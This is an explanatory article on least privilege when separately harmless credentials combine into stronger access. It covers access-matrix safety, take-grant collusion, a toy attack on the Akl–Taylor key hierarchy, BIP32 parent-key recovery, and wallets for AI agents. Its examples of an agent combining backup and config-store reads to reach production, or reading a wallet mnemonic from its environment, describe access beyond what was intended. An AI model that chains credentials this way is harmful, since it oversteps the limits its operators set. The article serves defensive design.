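# Least privilege when credentials can be combined to gain stronger access

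## How separate grants add up to more than was intended

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. A payroll program, for example, can read the salary file and little else. Administrators usually check the rule one grant at a time, asking whether the holder's job requires that permission. This check can miss permissions that are each harmless and necessary but may together let the holder recover a password or key that nobody meant it to have. The problem occurs in encryption schemes, company networks and cloud accounts, and more recently with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses its own steps and acts through tools and credentials.

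Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on machines that many people share. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, a program, an AI agent or a service account (an account that software uses). A grant is a permission or a credential that someone deliberately gives to a principal. A credential is data, such as a password, an encryption key or a token, whose possession lets a principal prove a right or open something. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

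Least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, is the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do little harm when it goes wrong. They added that the rule reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, so there are fewer programs to audit after a suspected misuse.

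A list of grants does not show everything a principal can reach. Suppose someone asks whether a user named O'Hara has any way to access file X. Checking the file's access list for his name is not enough, because he may have the right to change the list. If he lacks that right, he may still be able to change who has it, and so on upwards.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority, which the O'Hara question conflates. Permission covers what a principal may do directly to the objects it can access, while authority covers everything it can cause, including effects on objects through other programs and parties. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a system's password file and to talk to Bob, who does not have permission to read the file. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the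 file, although nobody has broken a rule.

Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the 1975 principle means least permission or least authority, and they called the difference enormous. Two Unix commands that both copy one file to another illustrate it. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the program receives two file names as text and must open the files itself. It needs the right to open any file the user might name, so the least authority it can work with is all of the user's authority over files. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens both files and passes them to the program already open. The program needs only those two files, although today's systems still let it run with the user's full rights. The least privilege for a task therefore depends partly on how the designer has arranged the task.

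Credentials make this problem worse because they are data. In the model Miller and Shapiro use, a person needs permission to access a file or a device, but need only know a number to have access to it. If Alice can figure out which number is your private key, she has the key. An access table can record who may open the folder that holds the key, but not who has since learned the key or what that person can now open elsewhere.

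### Derivation rules and closure

To find out what access a set of grants gives, an analyst has to write down how one piece of access leads to another. A derivation rule is a statement that whoever holds certain credentials or permissions can obtain another, such as "Whoever can read this folder can learn the password in it." The closure of a starting set of credentials and permissions is everything a principal can obtain from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears.

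The procedure starts with the set of permissions and credentials the principal holds. Each pass finds every rule whose conditions the set already meets, then adds what those rules yield to the set. The procedure stops after a pass that adds nothing new. If the system has n possible permissions and credentials, every pass except the last adds at least one of them, so there are at most n + 1 passes. The order of the rules within a pass does not affect the final set.

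An agent that maintains a company's servers might have two grants. It may read an encrypted backup, to check that last night's copy exists, and it may read the configuration store, to look up service addresses. Somebody has also put the backup's decryption key in the store. The backup contains a deployment token, a bearer token that lets anyone who holds it install new code on the production system that customers use.

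| Pass | Rule that applies | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Read access to the encrypted backup and to the configuration store |
| 1 | Whoever can read the store can learn the backup's key | The backup's key |
| 2 | Whoever can read the backup and has its key can read the contents | The deployment token |
| 3 | Whoever has the token can install code | Write access to production |
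| 4 | No rule adds anything | Nothing, so the procedure stops |

With only one of the two grants, an agent can't get the token it needs to reach production. An agent that can read only the store has a key but nothing to decrypt with it, and one that can read only the backup has an encrypted file it can't decrypt.

Let Cl(S) be the closure of a set S. A reviewer who checks each grant separately sees, at best, Cl({backup}) together with Cl({store}). The agent has Cl({backup, store}), which is larger because the rule in pass 2 needs two things at once. One such rule is enough to make the closure of the whole larger than the closures of the parts put together. If every rule in the system needed only one thing, the two would be equal, and a reviewer could safely check the grants one at a time, provided they followed each chain to its end.

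Whoever writes the list of rules has to know that the key is in the store and that the token is in the backup. If either fact is missing from the list, the procedure will wrongly clear the agent. The procedure also never removes anything from the set. That suits passwords and keys, which still work after they are used, but a token that expires after ten minutes or works only once may no longer work by the time the agent reaches the step that needs it. The closure can therefore include access that no actual sequence of steps would give.

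### The safety question

Researchers have long studied the general form of this problem under the name of safety. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a principal can ever acquire a particular right to an object. Their model is a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each principal, a column for each object, and in each cell the principal's rights over that object. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys principals and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands enters that right in a cell that did not have it before.

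Harrison and colleagues pointed out that a leak in this sense need not be bad, because a system in which rights never moved would be of little use. An owner can always give rights away, so a naive test would classify nearly every system as unsafe. They therefore proposed removing the owner, and anyone the owner trusts, from the table before running the test, so that it shows what the remaining parties could do on their own.

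No algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians had long known that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state. Each cell of the tape is represented by a party in the matrix, and each party owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that the party has over itself. The machine's current state is another right, held by the party at the reading head's position. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the head passes the last used cell, a command creates a new party. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A method that could decide safety for every system could therefore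 also decide whether each Turing machine reaches its final state, and no such method exists.

People often misunderstand this result to mean that nobody can ever calculate safety, as Miller and Shapiro complain. It means that someone can design rules for which the calculation is impossible. Harrison and colleagues had warned that it leaves open whether safety is decidable for individual systems and restricted classes of systems. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. They also argued for plainer versions of the safety question. One, which an administrator would ask, is whether a given party can get a given right to a given object that it lacked at the start. They proved that version undecidable too.

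The question becomes answerable if no new parties or objects can be created, because the table then has a fixed size and only finitely many states. But Harrison and colleagues placed this version of the problem in a class for which the running time probably grows exponentially. They also showed that the question is answerable when each command performs a single operation, but that restriction excludes even their simplified model of Unix, where making a file takes one operation to create it and another to record its owner.

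Safety can be hard to decide even when rules only add access, if principals can keep creating new principals. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports Harrison and Ruzzo's finding that safety is undecidable for add-only systems even if each command checks at most two rights, but decidable if each command checks only one. The backup example is easy because its rules only add access and draw on a fixed stock of permissions and credentials. Under these two conditions, the pass-by-pass procedure always finishes, and for a fixed set of rules the work grows as a polynomial in the size of the stock.

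The take-grant model gives a quick answer using a different method, and it allows unlimited creation of new parties. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) started from the observation that simple protection primitives can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments tend to overlook. The model represents a system as a graph, with arrows for rights, and has four rules. A principal with the "take" right over another party can take any right that party has. A principal with the "grant" right over another party can give that party any right the principal has. Principals can also create new parties and give up rights.

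Permission to grant rights in one direction can also let rights pass in the other. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) gives an example in which party a can grant rights to party c, and a wants a right that c holds over b. The existing permissions appear to let rights pass only from a to c. But a can create a new object d, over which it has both take and grant rights, and give c the right to grant to d. Then c grants its right over b to d, and a takes that right from d.

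If active parties cooperate, one can gain rights the other holds whenever a path of take and grant arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Passive objects such as files add some conditions about direction, but a search through the graph can still determine whether a right can be passed on, in time proportional to the graph's size. Creating new parties doesn't change the result, because the model's four fixed rules never let them open a route between groups that had no connection before. This fast test applies to a real system only if the system's behaviour fits those rules.

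An analyst who can't get an exact answer can still use a bound. Miller and Shapiro describe the usual kind, in which the analyst assumes the worst about every program and gets either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Closure is such a bound when the list of rules is complete.

### One holder or several

The server agent held both grants itself. Suppose instead that Alice can read the backup and Bob can read the store. Neither can reach production alone, but Alice can if Bob sends her the key. This is pooling, where two or more principals combine their credentials; cryptographers call it collusion. If A and B are what Alice and Bob each hold, production is in Cl(A ∪ B) but in neither Cl(A) nor Cl(B). The calculation is the same as before, but the reviewer's question is different, because an agent with both grants can act alone, whereas pooling requires Bob to cooperate, Bob to make a mistake,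 or one intruder to control both accounts. The same applies to several AI agents working on one job.

Checks that track only the movement of rights also miss pooling, because Bob's message changes no entry in any access table. Bishop therefore keeps separate rules for passing rights and passing information. Under his "spy" rule, for example, if x can read y and y can read z, information in z can reach x without any change in anyone's rights. This affects secrecy when the information is an ordinary document, but when it is a key, it can also give x new access.

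At least in the take-grant model, one can calculate how many principals have to take part. Snyder counted the parties that must actively apply a rule before a right can reach its destination. He called this number the conspiracy, found an exact way to compute its minimum, and gave a family of graphs in which it grows with the size of the graph. He also defined theft as gaining a right that no original holder ever grants. A holder may still help unknowingly by granting another right that looks unrelated. The backup example comes close to this, since nobody in it decides to give the agent the deployment token.

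Organisations also use joint authority on purpose. Under separation of duty, they split a task so that no single principal can complete it, as when one clerk enters a payment and another approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder list the technical form, separation of privilege, among their eight principles and credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

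Separation of duty has the same formal structure as the accident with Alice and Bob, in that the protected action lies outside each party's closure but inside the closure of the two together. The only difference is that separation of duty is deliberate. It can also fail without anyone noticing. If the approving clerk's password ends up in a shared folder that the first clerk can read, the first clerk can do both jobs alone, although the organisation chart still shows two people. Computing each clerk's closure separately would reveal this, provided the list of rules includes the folder's contents.

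### Four policies for access that a principal can derive

Once someone finds a path from a set of grants to a stronger right, the people in charge can respond in four ways, which they can mix in practice.

- Count derivable access as held. The reviewer judges the server agent by its closure and treats it as a party that can write to production. Someone must then defend that level of access or withdraw a grant.
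- Make the derivation impossible. The agent keeps both grants, and the designers remove a rule. They can move the backup's key out of the store or strip the token from the backup. They can also bind the token, which means tying it to one holder or one use, so that a copy is worthless in combination with anything the agent has.
- Require several parties on purpose. Production accepts new code only if a second principal approves it, and the designers make sure that the agent cannot derive the approval as well.
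- Accept the path and watch it. Both grants and the rules stay as they are, and an alarm goes off when anything except the restore program uses the backup's key. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a relative of this idea, compromise recording, and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet: a thief can get in, but the next user will see the damage. It depends on a record that the intruder cannot alter.

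The obvious objection to closure is that it overstates the risk. It treats a path that takes five seconds like a path that takes five years, and it includes paths that nobody will ever take. For example, a backup checker that only compares file sizes will never look for a key. Miller and Shapiro make a similar objection to three decades of formal work, which they say assumed that every program is hostile and so "proved" certain policies impossible that programmers had already put into practice. An analyst who takes the known behaviour of some programs into account can set tighter and more useful limits. An organisation that treated every possible path as an emergency would probably have to withdraw many grants that people need for their work.

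This seems right but incomplete, because both the effort a path takes and the behaviour of a program can change while the grants stay the same. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker typing one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days to try them all, so the password might seem adequate. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. They also warn that the effort needed to defeat many mechanisms can't be calculated this way, because the attacker is waiting for a hardware failure or searching for a mistake, and the length of such a search is very hard to estimate. AI agents that gather credentials by themselves are now reducing the effort the search takes.

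A program's past behaviour is no better a reason to leave a path out of the closure. The file-size checker is harmless as long as it runs the code that someone reviewed. If an intruder takes it over, or the company replaces it with an agent that decides on each run how to do the job, the observation that it never looks for keys no longer applies, but its two grants still lead to production. It therefore makes sense to keep a difficult or unlikely path in the closure, with a note of what it would require and why nobody is expected to take it, so that someone can correct the note when the facts change.

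## Key hierarchies: when lower keys reveal a higher one

In a key hierarchy, holders can derive further keys by design. Suppose an organisation encrypts each group of documents under its own key, and a department head needs to read everything her staff can read. The organisation could give her a copy of every key below her, but under that approach the person at the top would have to store all the keys. A hierarchical scheme instead gives each holder one secret, from which she can calculate the keys of all the levels below. Holders must not be able to calculate the keys of higher levels, even by pooling their secrets.

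### The Akl–Taylor scheme

Akl and Taylor published the first scheme of this kind in *Cryptographic Solution to a Multilevel Security Problem* (1983). They restated it with two co-authors in *An Optimal Algorithm for Assigning Cryptographic Keys to Control Access* (MacKinnon, Taylor and colleagues, 1985), which describes an organisation that sorts its users into security classes. Some classes rank above others, while some, such as sales and engineering, are unranked relative to each other. A central authority sends each message once, encrypted under the key of the class it is meant for, and every class at or above that one must be able to read it.

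The authority picks two large prime numbers, publishes their product M and keeps the primes secret. It also picks a secret number K_0 and assigns each class i a public whole number t_i. The key of class i is

K_i = K_0^(t_i) mod M,

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The authority chooses the exponents so that t_i divides t_j exactly when class j is at or below class i. Someone who holds K_i can then raise it to the power t_j/t_i, which gives K_0^(t_j), the key of class j.

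If class j is not at or below class i, then t_j/t_i is a fraction, so computing class j's key from class i's key requires extracting a root modulo M. For example, a holder of the key with exponent 2 needs its square root modulo M to get the key with exponent 1. The scheme assumes that extracting such roots is infeasible for anyone who does not know the two primes. RSA public-key encryption depends on the same assumption.

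A toy version has M = 7 × 11 = 77, K_0 = 5, and a root class with two sibling classes, A and B, below it. The exponents 1 for the root, 2 for A and 3 for B satisfy the rule because 1 divides both of the others, and neither 2 nor 3 divides another exponent. The root's key is 5, A's is 5² = 25, and B's is 5³ mod 77 = 48. The root can calculate both lower keys, but neither sibling can calculate another class's key without taking a square or cube root modulo 77.

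### How two siblings recover the root key

If A and B pool their keys, they can divide B's by A's, which gives K_0^(3 − 2) = K_0. In arithmetic modulo 77, dividing by 25 means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with 25 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. The inverse is 37, since 25 × 37 = 925 = 12 × 77 + 1. The siblings then compute 48 × 37 = 1,776 = 23 × 77 + 5, which gives them the root key, 5, and with it every key in the system. A larger M would not have stopped them, because computers find inverses quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits, and the siblings never had to extract a root.

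On her own, a holder with exponent t can obtain the powers of K_0 whose exponents are multiples of t. A can reach exponents 2, 4, 6 and so on, and B can reach 3, 6, 9 and so on. Together they can also use the rule that whoever holds K_0^s and K_0^t can obtain K_0^(s − t), which needs two keys at once, like the rule that opened the backup. This lets them reach every exponent of the form 2a + 3b, where a and b are integers. These exponents are the multiples of the greatest common divisor of 2 and 3, which is 1, so the pair can obtain every power of K_0, including K_0 itself.

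To prevent this, each class's exponent must not be divisible by the greatest common divisor of the exponents of all classes not entitled to that class's key. The toy version fails at the root because the greatest common divisor of 2 and 3 is 1, which divides the root's exponent.

Akl and Taylor's repair meets the condition by giving each class its own prime number. Each class's exponent is the product of the primes of all classes that are not at or below it.

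| Class | Its prime | Classes not at or below it | Exponent | Key modulo 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 2 | none | 1 | 5 |
| A | 3 | Root and B | 2 × 5 = 10 | 23 |
| B | 5 | Root and A | 2 × 3 = 6 | 71 |

The root can still calculate the other two keys, since 1 divides 10 and 6. If A and B pool their keys, they can calculate only powers of K_0 whose exponents are multiples of 2. The closest they get to the root key is K_0^(2 × 6 − 10) = K_0², which they find by squaring 71 and dividing by 23 to get 25. Pooling still gives them a number that neither could calculate alone, but that number is not the key of any class.

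The repair works in hierarchies of any shape because each class has a prime that divides the exponent of every class not entitled to its key, but not its own exponent. If any number of unentitled holders pool their keys and multiply and divide them, that prime still divides every exponent they reach, so they never reach the exponent of that class's key.

To finish the attack, A and B would have to find a square root of 25 modulo 77. This is easy in the toy example because they can try all the numbers below 77, or factor 77, find the square roots modulo 7 and modulo 11, and combine them. There are four answers, 5, 16, 61 and 72, and they can try each one on a message meant for the root of the hierarchy. When M has 600 digits, trying every number would take far too long, and the second method needs the two secret primes. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that finding square roots modulo M is as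 hard as factoring M, since anyone with a fast method for finding the square roots could use it to find the primes. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor M.

The repair also makes the exponents very large. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that a class at the bottom needs the product of almost all the primes in the system. With 20 classes, this can be the product of the first 19 odd primes, a 27-digit number. Their improvement divides the hierarchy into chains, in which each class is above the next, and uses powers of one prime along each chain. For 127 users in a hierarchy where each level is twice the size of the one above, they estimate that this shortens the least common multiple of the prime powers in use from about 285 digits to 210, which they call only a slight improvement. They also saw no easy way to add a user without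 changing keys throughout most of the system.

### What it means for a hierarchy to be secure

Akl and Taylor's proof covers holders who multiply powers of their keys together. It does not rule out attacks that use other calculations. Later researchers therefore started from a definition of security that does not depend on the method of attack. *Practical and Efficient Cryptographic Enforcement of Interval-Based Access Control Policies* (Crampton, 2018) informally defines a scheme as correct if authorised users can always derive their keys, and as secure if no group can derive a key unless at least one member was already entitled to it.

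In closure notation, the second requirement is that every key in Cl(A ∪ B) is also in Cl(A) or Cl(B). When this holds, a reviewer can judge each holder separately, as long as she counts every key below the holder's own.

Researchers use an imaginary attacker to test whether lower keys reveal a higher one. *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information via Tree Partitions* (Crampton, Farley and colleagues, 2016) describes two forms of this test. In both, the attacker learns the secrets of a chosen set of classes, representing users who pool their secrets, and picks a target class that none of those users may read. A scheme is secure against key recovery if the attacker cannot work out the target's key. It has key indistinguishability if the attacker, given a number that is either the target's key or random, cannot tell which it is.

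The second requirement is stricter. Suppose that A's key is F(r), where r is the root's key and F is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse. A cannot work out r, so the scheme is secure against key recovery. But she can test whether a given number is the root's key by applying F to it and comparing the result with her own key, so the scheme fails the second requirement. The Akl–Taylor scheme fails it in the same way, since A can raise the number to the power 10 and check whether the result is her own key.

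If the root's key came from a password, a way to check guesses would let A run through a list of likely passwords on her own machine without anyone noticing. Nobody will guess a key that is a long random number, but there is still a theoretical reason for the stricter rule. Designers use these keys in other cryptographic tools, whose security proofs usually assume that the key looks random to an attacker, and those proofs no longer apply if A can recognise it. In *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information*, Crampton, Farley and colleagues (2018) call key recovery essentially the weakest requirement one might set.

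The usual solution is to give each class two values, a secret and a key. Holders use the secret only to derive the secrets of the classes below and, through a one-way function, the key that encrypts their own class's documents. A then has nothing to test a suspected root key against, because no other class's secret or key is derived from that key.

Separating a class's decryption key from the secret used to derive the keys below it also helps with least privilege. A program that has to decrypt the files of one class can receive the key without the secret, so it can't derive the keys of any class below. If a single value served both purposes, the program could derive all of those keys too.

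Crampton and colleagues use a still stricter test in which the attacker also receives the document key of every class except the target, including those above it. They analyze a scheme that derives its secrets with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. They prove that if no attacker can tell this function from a truly random one with an advantage greater than ε, then no attacker of similar speed can pass the test on a hierarchy of n classes with an advantage greater than 2nε. For 100 classes, the guarantee is 200 times weaker than the function's own, which is a small loss when ε is tiny.

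### Publishing each lower key under the one above

A simpler construction avoids special arithmetic. The authority picks an independent random key for each class. For each class y directly below a class x, it publishes y's key encrypted under x's key. In the three-class example, it publishes A's key and B's key, each encrypted under the root's key, so anyone with the root's key can decrypt both. In a deeper hierarchy, a holder decrypts the key one level down, uses it to decrypt the next, and continues until she reaches the one she wants.

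If A and B pool their keys, they have two unrelated random numbers and two encrypted items that only the root's key opens. No calculation combines the two numbers into a third key, provided the encryption is sound. Each entry in the public list corresponds to a rule with one condition, "Whoever holds x's key can obtain y's", so pooling gives them access to nothing new. Akl and Taylor, by contrast, needed a property of prime numbers to keep pooled keys from opening another class.

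This basic form is secure against key recovery, but it fails the stricter test because A can check a suspected root key by using it to decrypt her entry in the list. Splitting each class's value into a secret and a key, as before, fixes this. Adding a class is also much easier than in the Akl–Taylor scheme. The authority chooses a new random key and publishes one more encrypted item for each class directly above, and the other holders keep their keys.

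Someone has to store the public list, keep it available and protect it against tampering. Its length depends partly on how many steps a holder may take to reach a key. An eight-class example in a 2018 paper by Crampton and colleagues has 10 pairs of classes in which one is directly above the other, and 23 pairs in which one is above the other at any distance. The authority can publish 10 items, in which case some holders must decrypt several keys in a row, or publish 23 so that every holder can reach any key they are entitled to in one step.

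One-way functions can remove the need for the list. If each class has only one class directly above it, the authority can calculate the lower secret from the higher one, and anyone who holds the higher secret can repeat the calculation. Some access tokens use the same idea to let a holder narrow a token but not widen it again. The method is harder to apply when a class has two classes directly above it, because both higher secrets would have to produce the same lower secret. It is unclear how to arrange that without letting users gain extra access by pooling their secrets.

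*Optimal Constructions for Chain-based Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies* (Crampton, Farley and colleagues, 2015) avoids the difficulty by splitting the hierarchy into chains and giving some users an extra secret for each chain they need to enter. The number of secrets depends on how the authority splits the hierarchy. For one hierarchy of eight classes with one user each, three different splits require 20, 17 and 13 secrets in total, and the most any user holds falls from four to three to two. The paper gives an efficient method for finding the best split. A user with two secrets in such a scheme has no more access than a user with one secret and a public list, so the number of credentials a user holds is a poor guide to whether she has too much access.

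Keys from a hierarchy can also control who may use a service. In *On the Use of Key Assignment Schemes in Authentication Protocols* (Alderman and Crampton, 2013), a user proves that she belongs to a group by encrypting a fresh challenge with the group's key, which she derives from her own. Her long-term key never encrypts anything, so an eavesdropper collects no material for attacking it. But if a protocol gives someone a key from the hierarchy for one session, the recipient can derive every key below it. Alderman and Crampton therefore recommend handing out only keys at the bottom of the hierarchy, or keys whose descendants nobody uses elsewhere.

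These definitions concern key holders who try to reach classes above or beside their own. A stolen root key still opens every class, and a scheme can meet the strictest definition while giving a department head far more access than her work requires. Attribute-based encryption, where a key reflects a combination of attributes such as job and location, must also prevent holders from gaining extra access by pooling their keys, but it doesn't arrange access into ordered classes.

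### A read-only key and one stolen child key

In cryptocurrency wallets, two harmless-looking keys can combine in much the same way as A's and B's, with subtraction in place of division. The owner of some bitcoins spends them by signing a transaction with a private key. Others use the matching public key to check the signature, and a hash of the public key serves as an address for payments. Anyone with the private key can calculate the public key, but the reverse calculation would take about 2^128 operations with the best known methods.

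Early Bitcoin software generated every key at random, so owners had to keep making new backups. Wuille (2012), in *Hierarchical Deterministic Wallets*, set out a standard called BIP32 (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 32), in which a wallet derives a tree of keys from one seed, so owners only need to back up the seed once. With BIP32, a web shop's server can also calculate a new address for each order without having any private key, so an intruder on the server can see the incoming payments but cannot spend them.

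To derive child number i from a parent's private key k, the wallet goes through three steps.

1. It takes the parent's public key, the number i and the parent's chain code, which is 32 bytes of extra data.
2. It feeds them into a keyed hash function, which returns 64 bytes.
3. It reads the first 32 bytes as a number h_i and adds it to the parent's key, so that the child's private key is k_i = k + h_i mod n, where n is a fixed public number. The other 32 bytes become the child's chain code.

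The server holds what the standard calls an extended public key, which consists of the parent's public key and chain code. These are the ingredients of step 2, so the server can calculate h_i as well. By combining h_i with the parent's public key, it gets the child's public key and therefore a new address. But anyone who has the extended public key and learns a single child's private key can reverse step 3:

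k = k_i − h_i mod n.

With n = 101, a parent key of 37 and h_1 = 58, the first child's key is 37 + 58 = 95. If h_2 = 71, the second child's key is 37 + 71 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. A thief who has only the first child's key can empty one address, and an intruder who has only the extended public key knows h_1 and h_2 but can't spend anything. Together they can calculate the parent's key, 95 − 58 = 37, and from it every other child's key, including the 7. If the stolen key belongs to a grandchild instead, they can still recover the parent's key by calculating the numbers added at both levels and subtracting them.

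A reviewer who checked these grants one at a time would probably approve both, because the extended public key looks like read access and the child key controls one address. Wuille's specification warns about this combination, calling it "[o]ne weakness that may not be immediately obvious", and recommends treating extended public keys more carefully than ordinary public keys. Vitalik Buterin wrote about the flaw in Bitcoin Magazine in 2013 and announced software that exploits it.

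A company can expose its master private key by combining two arrangements that are each safe alone. *Hierarchical deterministic Bitcoin wallets that tolerate key leakage* (Gutoski and Stebila, 2015) describes a treasurer who gives each department manager one child private key, so that managers cannot spend each other's money. The company also gives an auditor the master public key, so that she can follow every payment without being able to make one. The auditor and any one manager can then pool their keys, recover the master private key and take all the company's funds.

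### Hardened keys

Wuille added hardened derivation to the standard in April 2013, fourteen months after the first version, to address this problem. In step 2, the wallet feeds the parent's private key into the hash function instead of the public key. The child's key is still the parent's key plus a number, but someone who has the extended public key can no longer calculate that number. In the toy example, the thief has the child's key, 95, but doesn't know to subtract 58 to get the parent's key.

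Hardening stops the web server from calculating child addresses with the extended public key, because step 2 now requires the private key. The owner therefore has to choose between convenience and protection at each level of the tree. The standard's default layout hardens the accounts just below the master key but not the addresses inside each account. An attacker who gets one address's private key and the account's extended public key can then compromise the whole account, but not the master key or the other accounts. The documentation for Ripple Custody describes a similar layout, in which the first three levels of the tree are always hardened.

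Of the four policies, the designers chose to make deriving a higher key from lower ones impossible near the top of the hierarchy and to accept it near the bottom. This boundary seems sensible, provided the owner does not put everything in one account and people know which of their "public" keys they have to protect.

Gutoski and Stebila designed a wallet to keep public derivation but avoid the weakness. It has m master private keys. A public hash function gives each child its own list of m numbers, and the child's private key is the sum of the master private keys, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the list. Anyone with the m master public keys can calculate the child's public key in the same way.

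Suppose m = 2, the master keys are 37 and 12, and the arithmetic is again modulo 101. A child with multipliers 3 and 5 has the private key 3 × 37 + 5 × 12 = 171, which leaves 70. A thief who steals it knows that 3x + 5y = 70, but 101 different pairs satisfy that equation. A second stolen child, with multipliers 2 and 1 and the key 86, gives the equation 2x + y = 86. Only x = 37 and y = 12 satisfy both equations, so the thief now has the entire wallet. The wallet can withstand up to m − 1 stolen keys, so a company with t departments needs m to be greater than t in case the auditor and all the managers work together.

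Gutoski and Stebila prove only that recovering all the master keys from fewer than m stolen child keys is at least as hard as the one-more discrete logarithm problem. They do not prove that a thief cannot recover another child's key or forge a signature. They also warn that the one-more problem might be easier than the problem Bitcoin relies on, and that someone could conceivably solve it in 2^64 steps, whereas Bitcoin's would take 2^128.

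For the treasurer and the auditor, hardened keys work nearly as well as Gutoski and Stebila's wallet. The treasurer can give each department a hardened account and give the auditor each account's extended public key, much as Wuille's specification suggests for audits. With t departments, the auditor stores t extended public keys, while Gutoski and Stebila's wallet requires at least t + 1 master public keys. With their wallet, however, the auditor can derive a new department's public key without asking the treasurer, and she cannot recover the master private keys even if she combines her keys with every manager's. With hardened accounts, an auditor who obtains the private key of a single address inside a department can recover that department's whole account.

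### Wallets for AI agents

Several companies now offer wallets that let AI agents hold and spend money, and these differ in whether the agent's machine ever has the seed. MetaMask's *Architecture* page for its Agent Wallet describes two modes. In the first, the keys stay on a server in a trusted execution environment, which isolates them from other software, so that agents can't get into the user's main wallet. In the second, the user supplies a mnemonic, a list of words that encodes a wallet's seed. MetaMask tells users to put the mnemonic in an environment variable, never on the command line, and offers to encrypt it on disk. The page does not discuss derived or hardened keys.

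Whoever has the mnemonic can rebuild the whole tree. If a user supplies the mnemonic for her main wallet, the agent's machine holds the root of every account in it, including those the agent never needs. An agent that can run commands can often read its own environment variables, so it could read a mnemonic stored there. Hardening doesn't help, because it only stops people from deriving higher keys from lower ones, and the agent would already have the root. Apex Fusion, which runs a blockchain called Vector, documents a similar setup in which each agent's wallet comes from a mnemonic, usually of 15 words, from which the agent can derive several addresses.

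Wuille's BIP32 specification already suggests a narrower option, in which each office of a business gets the key of one hardened account and headquarters keeps the master key. An owner could treat an agent as another office, giving it access to everything in its own account and nothing outside it. In MetaMask's second mode, which takes a mnemonic, the user can set the same limit by creating a separate mnemonic for the agent and moving a small balance into that wallet. Ethereum's *Non-wallet usage of keys derived from BIP-32 trees* applies the idea to keys that do not control money, reserving a separate hardened branch for them so that they are as safe as independent keys but share one backup with the wallet.

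Other designs let agents sign transactions without seeing the private key. MoonPay (2026), a cryptocurrency payments company, released one such design, the Open Wallet Standard. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the software keeps keys in an encrypted store on the user's machine and checks spending limits, permitted contracts and time limits before decrypting a key. It then signs the transaction and wipes the key from memory.

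The Open Wallet Standard's documentation gives m/44'/60'/0'/0/0 as an example path to an address in the key tree. Apostrophes mark hardened levels, so the last two levels are not hardened. Anyone who obtains the address's private key and the account's extended public key can therefore compute the account's private key. The protection depends on the address key never leaving the store. An agent that cannot read the key can still ask the software to sign with it, and the spending rules determine what the agent can do with the money.

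## Attribute-based encryption: keys that must not work when pooled

Attribute-based encryption lets someone encrypt a file for everyone who fits a description, without listing their names. A hospital might encrypt a patient's record under the policy "doctor AND cardiology" and store it on a server it doesn't trust. An issuer gives each user a private key based on her attributes. Carol is a doctor in cardiology, so her key opens the record. Alice is a doctor in another department, and Bob is a clerk in cardiology. Together they have both attributes, but pooling their keys should not open the record.

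Key hierarchies must also resist pooling, but nobody in a hierarchy needs to combine keys from separate branches. Attribute-based encryption has to let Carol combine her two attributes while preventing Alice and Bob from pooling theirs.

### Keys that anyone can combine

Suppose the issuer made one key for all doctors and another for everyone in cardiology, and the hospital encrypted the record under both keys, one after the other. Carol could remove both layers, but so could Alice and Bob together, each removing one, because every doctor has the same doctor key. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) calls resistance to this kind of pooling the defining property of attribute-based encryption, and excludes an earlier scheme by Kapadia, Tsang and Smith because it lacks that property.

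Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, is designed for pooling. A dealer splits a secret into shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing. For k = 2, the dealer can hide the secret 5 in the line 5 + 2x and hand out its values at x = 1 and x = 2, which are 7 and 9. Anyone with both shares can calculate 2 × 7 − 9 = 5, but one share reveals nothing because a line through that point can have any value at x = 0. For larger k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. A company could split a backup key among five directors so that any three could restore the backup. It shouldn't matter whether one person has collected all three shares.

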